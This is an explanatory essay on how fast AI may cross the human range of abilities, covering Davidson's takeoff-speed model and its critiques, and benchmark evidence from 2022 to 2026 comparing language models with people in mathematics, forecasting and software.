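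A fast takeoff would be unusual in economic history. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a reconstruction of world output since 5000 BC and divides the time each doubling took by the time the next one took. The doubling that ended in 1820 took 223 years, and the next two took 83 and 33 years, which gives ratios of 2.7 and 2.5. Every later ratio has been below 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as a fast takeoff, and the only likely precedent is the invention of farming. Christiano expected ratios of about 2 during the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and gave a ratio above 8 a chance of more than 20%.

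### Davidson's gap

Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast ability and output separately because output can lag behind ability. Open Philanthropy published his model in 2023. The model extended *Bio Anchors*, a report in which Ajeya Cotra had used comparisons with living brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation would be enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median estimate of that amount was 10³⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

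The approach assumes that enough computation would produce AGI without a wholly new kind of method, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed.

To get a length of time from this, Davidson needed a second point on the scale. He chose AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and defined the effective FLOP gap as

effective compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks / effective compute to train AI that can do 20% of them.

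A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a worker does with the brain. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority.

Workers receive about half of the world's $100 trillion annual output, so AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to the economy. Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary choice. A single success such as driving might be enough to reach a 5% starting point, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

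Davidson's gap runs from tasks that are easy for AI to tasks that are hard for it, while the human range compares people who do the same tasks well or badly. A system could reach the 20% level by being superhuman at a fifth of the world's cognitive work and useless at the rest, which is not true of any person. His endpoint is also a competent professional in every field rather than Einstein. The gap could therefore be much wider or much narrower than the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

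Davidson compared the gap to a flood rising over Moravec's landscape of abilities, with the water level representing computing power. If the area of each region is proportional to the wages people earn from the abilities in it, the gap is how far the water must rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak.

The gap is between separate training runs, so it leads to an estimate of development time, but it also has an implication for training time. Suppose a run that produces AGI lasts 100 days, and AI at the 20% level needs a ten-thousandth of the computation. The run will have used that much after 14 minutes. The network would reach the 20% level later than that, because a large, barely trained network usually does worse than a smaller one fully trained with the same computation. It would still cross the whole gap within the 100 days.

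### How wide the gap might be

Davidson's best guess was a gap of four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. He combined several kinds of evidence, all of which he considered weak.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| What AGI needs, and how limited AI was in 2023 | Below about 9 |
| Improvement of language models with more computation | About 5 |
| Brain size in humans and other animals | About 2 |
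| Extra computation for learning long tasks | Above 5 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than the other evidence suggests |
| Davidson's overall judgement | About 4, range 1 to 8 |

Davidson thought that 300 times more effective compute than the best systems had used, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, would still not be enough for the 20% level. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap between the 20% level and AGI is at most nine orders of magnitude.

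Davidson based his estimate from language models partly on the experience of using them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more, and anyone could try both and see how much better GPT-3 was. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI across the gap, which would require five orders of magnitude more computation.

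He also used an extrapolation of how larger GPT models would score on a set of benchmarks. In it, models passed 90% on the easiest benchmark about four orders of magnitude of computation before they did on the hardest. He reduced this to three because newer training methods made better use of computation, then added a guess of two because paid work is much more varied than language tests. The total was again five orders of magnitude.

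Different kinds of training can also require very different amounts of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but used roughly 20,000 times as much computation. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's and others only training like GPT's, the computation they need would differ by more than four orders of magnitude for this reason alone.

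A related argument is based on the length of a lesson, meaning how long a system has to work before it can learn whether it did well. If AI can learn a fifth of paid tasks from ten-second lessons but needs month-long lessons for the hardest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude, because a month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he wasn't sure that the length of a lesson is a useful concept.

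One reason to think the gap is smaller is that the tasks in most jobs depend on one another, and companies have arranged them for a person who knows the whole context. Companies usually take decades to reorganise work around a machine that does only part of it. If they have just a few years, an AI may need to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before it can readily take over a fifth of it.

### From brain size to computation

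The brain-size estimate is where the older argument about similar brains enters the model. Davidson started from data suggesting that a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 steps of 10%, because

log(10) / log(1.1) ≈ 24.2, and 24.2 × 5 ≈ 121 IQ points.

He judged that 120 points would be enough to cross the gap. To convert brain size into training computation, he treated a brain ten times as large as a neural network ten times as large. Developers usually train a larger network on proportionally more data, and the computation needed is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data:

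10 × 10 = 100,

or two orders of magnitude. But a person with a larger brain doesn't live through ten times as much experience. If the network's data stays the same, the computation rises only tenfold and the gap is one order of magnitude.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives a similar answer. Humans have about three times as many synapses, so a network three times as large with three times the data would need nine times the computation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that this might be enough to get from the 20% level to AGI, if chimpanzees can do almost a fifth of our work. By the same method as before, tripling brain size would add nearly 60 IQ points.

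Davidson called this a heroic extrapolation. Like Grace's estimate of the effect of doubling brain size, it extends a weak correlation far beyond the size of any human brain. The largest meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.24, which implies about 3.6 IQ points for each 10% increase in brain size rather than five, and reduces the gain from a tenfold increase from 120 points to 87. Psychologists calibrate IQ scales by comparing people with one another, so no IQ test could confirm a difference of 120 points, which is eight standard deviations.

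A more basic weakness is that the estimate treats intelligence as a single scale. A person with a higher IQ tends to be better at nearly everything, while AI can be superhuman at one task and fail at the next. Davidson acknowledged that the evidence from brains ignores this unevenness, which is the main reason his best guess was four orders of magnitude rather than one or two. He gave the narrow human range some weight, but he didn't think it could show how far AI has to go.

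### From the gap to years

Davidson broke the growth of effective compute into the three factors that Genewein and colleagues later used: the efficiency of algorithms, computation per dollar and spending. He first estimated how fast each would grow if AI contributed nothing to research or investment. He expected growth to speed up at "wake-up", when investors and governments recognise what advanced AI could be worth. He forecast that after wake-up, algorithms would improve by 31% a year, computation per dollar would at first double every three years (a growth rate of 23% a year), and world spending on AI chips would grow by about 22% a year. These rates compound continuously, so they can be added to give 76% a year. Dividing by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts this to 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson used about 0.4 because hardware progress accelerates later in his forecast.

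Spending on a single run can grow faster than this for a while, because one company can use a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated that, as of 2023, the share used for the largest run could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude, and that by 2030 it could grow by only one or two more. Once the largest run uses as many of the world's chips as anyone can gather, it can grow only as fast as the world makes more and better chips.

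Davidson assumed that the growing share would cover one of the four orders of magnitude in his best-guess gap. The other factors must cover the remaining three, which takes

3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years,

or about eight. The average speed over the whole gap is then about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The share matters much more if the gap is small. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the growing share covers half of it, and the crossing takes two to three years.

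The Full Takeoff Model simulates the same process in more detail.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The full model adds delays and bottlenecks, which lengthen the crossing from eight years to twelve. It then lets AI do some of the research and economic work that leads to better AI, which shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5.

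Davidson explained this factor with a toy model. Let x be the fraction of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that progress without AI's help reduces x at a constant speed of 1. Going from x = 0.8 to zero then takes 0.8 units of time. Now suppose that people concentrate on the tasks still left to them, so that progress speeds up to 1/x. The time becomes

0.8² / 2 = 0.32,

and 0.8 / 0.32 = 2.5.

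Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. He discarded combinations that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks, or more than 5% of those in AI research and chip design. This reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Some runs also assumed that AI research is easier to automate than other work, so that AI was already speeding up its own development when it reached the 20% level. That lowered the median to 2.9 years. Takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth.

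The estimate also depends on which tasks are counted. The median is 4.3 years from when AI can do 20% of AI research and chip design to when it can do all of it. The figure for the whole economy is shorter partly because that period starts after AI has taken over much of the research.

Davidson saw his result as a reply to Christiano. He thought AI might well improve gradually, with weaker systems before stronger ones, and still go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to all of it within a few years. Allowing for things the model left out, he put the probability that this would take less than a year at about 25%, less than three years at about 50%, and less than ten at about 80%. He also guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, because AGI could do the research itself.

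### Objections to the model

AI crossed the human range slowly in chess, Go and draughts, which makes a forecast that it will learn most paid work in under ten years look far too optimistic. Davidson suggested several explanations for this conflict. Developers of game programs increased their computing power more slowly than AI companies do now, and their programs couldn't help with the research. People who are paid to play also cover a much smaller range of skill than everyone who plays.

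Both points make a large difference in chess. The full human range spans 8.6 orders of magnitude, which would take about 61 years at the programs' historical growth rate but 17 years at Davidson's 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If paid play starts at a rating of 2500, the range from there to the best human spans only 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about three years at Davidson's rate. The two points reconcile the model with the chess record fairly well. The chess figures also show that the full human range in a single game can be as wide as the top of Davidson's estimate for the whole economy.

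In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer objects that the range of skill within one activity is weak evidence about the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI. Hardly any amateur Go players can earn a living from the game, so the full range of Go skill is the wrong range for measuring paid work. The reviewer considers brain size more relevant, because people of different general ability hold different jobs, but says it gives only a minimum for the gap because it leaves out tasks that are unusually hard for AI.

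The reviewer also objected to Davidson averaging such minimums. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five, not the average of three and a half. Some of the difficulties might also add up. The hardest language task might need four orders of magnitude more computing power than the easiest, and a task that requires AlphaStar's kind of training might need another four. This is a strong objection to the best guess of four. A gap of six would take about 12.5 years to cross in Davidson's simple calculation, with one order of magnitude coming from the growing share and five from everything else.

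The same reviewer gave reasons to expect a faster takeoff. One is that better algorithms may be worth more in larger training runs. When researchers compared transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with an older type called the LSTM, the transformers' advantage grew with the amount of computation. The reviewer calculated that a multiplier measured at 10²⁴ FLOP would be too small by a factor of

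(10¹²)^0.18 ≈ 150

at 10³⁶. With three such advances, the error would be a factor of several million. This assumes that a pattern from small experiments holds over twelve more orders of magnitude, but it does show how much depends on treating algorithms as a fixed multiplier.

The model also can't represent a sudden discovery. The reviewer could imagine a new trick taking AI "rapidly over the finish line", and gave the example of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance that AI would make more than ten years of ordinary progress at once somewhere around the human range. Developers later built models around written reasoning, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. This improved AI considerably but didn't take it to AGI.

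The model also leaves out delays between developing an AI and using it, though Davidson partly allowed for them by requiring that organisations be able to adopt the AI within a year. The reviewer pointed out that delays also affect the course of takeoff, because growth can't keep accelerating without limit if every improvement has to wait a fixed time before it contributes to the next. Davidson answered that delays should be short inside AI companies, which don't have to win over customers and face less regulation. He lengthened his own forecasts by about 30% to account for delays and other practical difficulties.

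Someone who examined the model's code found a less visible problem. The code calculates how much computation AI needs to do 5% of tasks from the AGI requirement and the gap:

requirement for 5% = AGI requirement / gap^(9.5/7).

With Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI and 10⁴ for the gap, AI at the 5% level needs about 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation, but that AI at the 20% level still needs 10³², the AGI requirement rises to 10³⁹ and the gap to 10⁷. This change also lowers the requirement for the 5% level nearly twelvefold, to 3.2 × 10²⁹. Investors in the model then start spending more about two and a half years earlier, which speeds up progress. When the critic reran the model without the link between the hardest tasks and the 5% requirement, takeoff took about 11 years instead of 8.6.

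The reviewer's last complaint was that nobody had tested the model against events. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, or looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

### The 2023 inputs against later figures

Several of the inputs can now be checked. The table compares Davidson's forecast for the period after wake-up, when the largest training run is still taking a growing share of chips, with the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues gave in 2026.

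| Yearly growth | Davidson, 2023 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Spending | 2.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Effective compute | 4.4 times | 11 times |

Davidson's estimate of spending growth was almost exactly right, though spending reached that rate sooner than he expected. He was furthest off on algorithms. Most measurements in particular fields already showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he cautiously assumed that algorithms for training AGI would improve more slowly. He warned that a higher figure would speed up takeoff. With 11-fold growth a year, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in a little under four years without any help from AI, about half as long as in his simple calculation. The correction for algorithms is the largest and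 the least certain, because their efficiency is the hardest of these inputs to measure.

In early 2025, another forecaster re-ran the full model with newer inputs. The online version had predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks around 2040. When the forecaster raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year (the model's rate before wake-up) to about 12 times a year, the predicted date moved to late 2034.

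The re-run also changed the starting point, assuming that the best systems of 2024, which had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. It kept Davidson's spacing, with two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20% of tasks and four more between 20% and 100%. Because AI had apparently reached this level much earlier than Davidson expected, the requirement for AGI fell from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

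The 2.5% figure is little more than a guess. Its author pointed to tests in which AI models matched people who had spent a few hours on the same research problems, but conceded that it was hard to derive a share of all research tasks from such results. There was no new evidence for the width of the gap, so the re-run shows how Davidson's model responds to faster growth and an earlier start, but can't confirm that the gap is four orders of magnitude wide.

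It also included three scenarios with different inputs. In the central one, AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and all of them by the end of 2028, so the crossing takes about two years. The cautious scenario reaches full automation around 2036. In the aggressive one, AI does every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December of that year.

The limit on the share of chips still applies to these faster forecasts. If spending on the largest run grows 2.5 times a year while world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, as Davidson assumed, the largest run's share doubles every year. A run that uses 1% of the world's chips would then reach 10%, the maximum in the model, in a little over three years. After that, effective compute would grow less than sixfold a year instead of 11-fold, and any remaining gap would take about 40% longer to cross.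 If the world's supply of chips grows faster than Davidson assumed, the largest run would reach the limit later. The re-run predicted that the cost of data centres would slow growth in any case, because keeping up the pace beyond about 2030 would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of models.

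## 2022 to 2026: language models measured against human levels

Forecasters who start from computing power have to guess how much more of it each higher level of ability requires. Language models can be compared with people more directly because they can take the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field scored 81%, so AI passed them on that test when a model first scored higher.

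No single test is useful for long, though. A test that separates an average person from a graduate is usually too easy to separate a good specialist from the best one, and the leading models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers have to combine many tests to track AI across the human range.

### How the index joins tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index can place models that took different tests on one scale. In its formula, a model's expected score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Two models can be compared if they share a test, and models with no test in common can be compared through a chain of other models that share tests.

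Suppose model A scores 20% on a test and model B scores 60%. If the test's slope is 1, the formula puts B ahead by

ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 1.8 units.

On a harder test with the same slope, B scores 5% and model C scores 30%, which puts C about 2.1 units ahead of B. C is then about 3.9 units ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

A computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scores can't determine the scale's zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. They can't determine the size of a unit either, so the paper sets both by convention. Epoch AI's published index uses a different convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and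 GPT-5 at 150.

A test's slope measures how sharply it separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Progress on the index has been uneven. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the model that overtook it nearly a year later scored only 0.3 points more. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *FAQ* equates five points with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, at least when the index was launched.

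### Placing people on the scale

An index score doesn't show how a model compares with a person, so in 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human groups to the data as if they were extra models. The researchers collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted the people into groups and reran the calculation.

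| Group | Who they were | Score | AI reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Paid online workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists, typically with a PhD in the subject | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | The best individual results | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

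The distance from average to expert and the distance from expert to top performer are equal:

2.54 − 0.55 = 1.99
4.53 − 2.54 = 1.99

The development times are also equal, at 29 months each, from December 2022 to May 2025 and from May 2025 to October 2027. The whole crossing takes 58 months, a little under five years.

The researchers drew a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date and read off where it met each human level. On a straight line, equal distances always take equal times, so the two periods don't confirm each other. The actual finding is that the human levels are equally spaced, and this depends on the index's choice of curve, which is open to the general objection about units of ability.

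### How much the human scores can bear

Most of the groups have only two to four scores each. The top performers have two. A leading player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on the hardest problems in the MATH set. The average human's position also comes from two scores, not counting the benchmarks the researchers excluded. Online workers got 34.5% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 88.4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

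High scores are especially hard to convert into a level of ability. Under the formula, someone who scores 90% is ln(9)/α above the test's difficulty. With the slopes of Epoch AI's two examples, the distance is

2.2 / 0.08 ≈ 27 points on WeirdML
2.2 / 0.21 ≈ 10 points on ARC-AGI.

The same score can therefore place a person 17 points higher or lower depending on the test's slope, and the best models take more than a year to gain 17 points. The projection for top performers has a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, but this does not include uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale.

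The labels are debatable as well. A later version of the work lists the same olympiad medallist as a domain expert instead of a top performer. It also lists the MMLU score first credited to domain experts, an estimate by the test's creators, under a group of top high-school students.

The most serious problem came from benchmarks that are easy for people but have been hard for models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks for this reason, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense. When it added them back, the average human scored higher than the domain expert.

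This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, and they did very well on questions that the index rated as difficult because models failed them. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science exams, and they scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers tried filling in some of the missing scores by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, whose rating still seemed too high.

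Better data might correct the order of the human groups, but the index would still give each model only one number. That number can't show that a model may solve a doctoral chemistry problem yet fail a simple question about where objects are in a room. A person who can solve the chemistry problem can almost certainly answer the simple question too. Excluding the eight benchmarks makes the human levels look sensible by removing much of the evidence that models were behind humans.

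One reader objected that AI can't have passed average people, generalists and experts, since all of them still have jobs. The researchers answered that experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models. Both points are reasonable, because the crossing dates apply to technical questions with definite answers, which are only part of most jobs.

### Four abilities instead of one

In late August 2026, the lab's researchers published a version with four abilities. Each benchmark gives a different weight to each ability, and the model's expected score is

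g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Each θ is one of the four abilities, each a is that ability's weight on the benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score expected from guessing. One ability might have nearly all the weight on a test of abstract puzzles, while a different one might have nearly all the weight on a chemistry exam. Because the terms are added, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

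The researchers didn't choose the abilities in advance. They named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract visual puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from science exams and research-level mathematics
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks that require a series of actions
- older question-answering tests, which most models had already nearly mastered by 2024

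This version keeps the human-easy benchmarks and predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than the single scale does. But it needs far more information than the data contain. Models and human groups had taken only 6% of the possible tests, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. So the researchers added two assumptions: a domain expert had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and each new release in a family of models was likely to improve on the previous one. Because these assumptions build in the sensible order of the human groups, that order can't count as evidence that the method works.

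The results show that a single date for AI crossing the human range is misleading. In scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models had already passed every human group. On one chemistry test, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers thought the gap mainly showed that models can recall facts from across a whole field, which few specialists can do.

On agentic work, the best models were only reaching the skilled generalist's level in August 2026. If recent progress continues, they will pass a committee of domain experts by the middle of 2027. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person and were at about the skilled generalist's level. They are projected to reach the domain expert's level by spring 2027 and pass the top performer by mid-2028. The projection includes no dates for the fourth ability because nobody had run the older tests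 of it on the newest models.

These dates come from six of the ten runs. In the other four, models were about to overtake every human group on agentic work but were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. Both sets fit the scores equally well, so it is unclear from this evidence whether the best AI of summer 2026 was better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles.

A newer result suggests that the fluid-intelligence dates may be too late. The forecast assumed about two more years of steady progress to the top human level. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released after these forecasts, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves very little room for improvement on that test. ARC-AGI-3 is the successor to two of the puzzle tests that define this ability, though one benchmark doesn't establish the model's level on all such puzzles.

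### Mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest sequence of human levels, because its problems get harder from school to competitions to research. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, tests the lowest of these levels. Qualified adults scored 97% on it. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 92%, slightly below the adults.

The next level is competition mathematics. On the hardest MATH problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and an olympiad medallist scored 90%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. Five of the teenage contestants got full marks, so the best of them were still ahead of the models.

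FrontierMath is harder, with problems that can take specialists hours or days. Teams of strong mathematics students and experts collectively solved 35% of a sample of these problems in four and a half hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to OpenAI. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the teams worked on a different selection of problems under a short time limit.

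On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

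Language models took 28 months to go from GPT-4's school arithmetic to the olympiad, and another 16 to go from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis. Over those 44 months, they went from roughly the level of a careful adult at simple word problems to proving a theorem that no human had been able to prove.

The endpoint, however, measured a model and a mathematician working together, while the earlier levels measured what a model could do alone on problems that somebody else had chosen. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". None of these tests measure the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, which is also part of a mathematician's work. Even so, if the scale runs from solving easy problems to solving the hardest ones, AI reached the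 top of the human range by November 2026.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful way to compare models with people because the answers don't exist when the questions are set, so they can't be in a model's training data. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

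Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is

100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability).

In about a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the professionals to roughly equal to them. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the professionals would give 50.13% where the bots gave 50%.

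That year covers only the top of the human range. Professional forecasters are chosen for their strong records, and pooling ten forecasts cancels many individual mistakes, so their team is probably better than most of its members. The comparison doesn't show when the bots overtook an ordinary person. It also ends in a tie, so AI had reached the level of the best human team without clearly passing it. But in September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

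### Software

Software has the most detailed measurements, though they compare models with tasks rather than with levels of human skill. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do programming, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. Their times measure how hard each task is. METR then has each model attempt the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve of the form

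chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs and β is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

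GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours. METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in early 2025, was that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019.

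The speed surprised people who follow these figures closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is roughly at the top of the range she had thought likely.

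The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because that model could do most of the tasks METR had. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and the other times were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line without changing its slope.

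Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between two and thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to advance very quickly through the two-to-thirty-minute range. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so this effect can't explain the rapid growth from hours to a week.

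Time horizons also can't show when AI passed the average programmer or the best one. Someone who can't program would never finish most of METR's tasks, and an expert who already knows the software might need much less time than METR's contractors, who start with little background, like new employees. A model with a horizon of a week can do some work that takes a newcomer a week, but that doesn't mean it can replace an experienced engineer for a week.

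Evidence from workplaces suggests a much lower level. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the capabilities index with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. This lag may be growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

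Company data have their own biases, since employees choose which tasks to give an AI and real work is harder to score than a test. But these biases alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, and METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

### Above the best humans and below average ones

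METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes tasks that no program can mark automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same month, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

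The people in these comparisons were skilled, so a model that falls short of them isn't necessarily below the average person. Models probably are below average at physical control, since GPT-6.2 Astra often failed with the simulated humanoid, even though its predecessor had almost mastered FrontierMath. Learning during a task may be another weakness. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to improve with experience.

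Even within one field, a model's abilities can be uneven. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its 50% success rate at that length was mostly an average of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. Differences across fields that have good benchmarks are modest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 index points in mathematics and 164 in software, a gap of about five months at 14 points a year. The gaps are larger between these fields and work that is hard to score.

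A simple example with invented numbers shows what this does to a single measure of ability. Suppose there are two skills. The average person scores 1.5 on each and the best people score 3.5. A model scores 4 on the first skill and 1 on the second, so it is above the best humans at one and below the average person at the other. If a test gives a share w of its weight to the first skill, the model's overall score is

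4w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 3w.

The model is below the average person if w is less than one sixth and above the best people if w is more than five sixths. Between those values, it falls inside the human range, so whoever chooses the mix of questions can place the same model at any human level.

The mix also determines the crossing date. Suppose both skills improve by one point a year.

| What the AI has to do | Passes the average person | Passes the best people | Crossing time |
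|---|---|---|---|
| First skill | 2.5 years ago | 6 months ago | 2 years |
| Equal mix of both | 1 year ago | 1 year from now | 2 years |
| Second skill | 6 months from now | 2.5 years from now | 2 years |
| Beat the average person at either skill, then the best people at both | 2.5 years ago | 2.5 years from now | 5 years |

AI crosses the human range in two years on each skill, but five years pass between the first sign of human-level ability on either skill and the end of human superiority on both. The extra three years come from the delay between the two skills, not from how widely people differ in ability.

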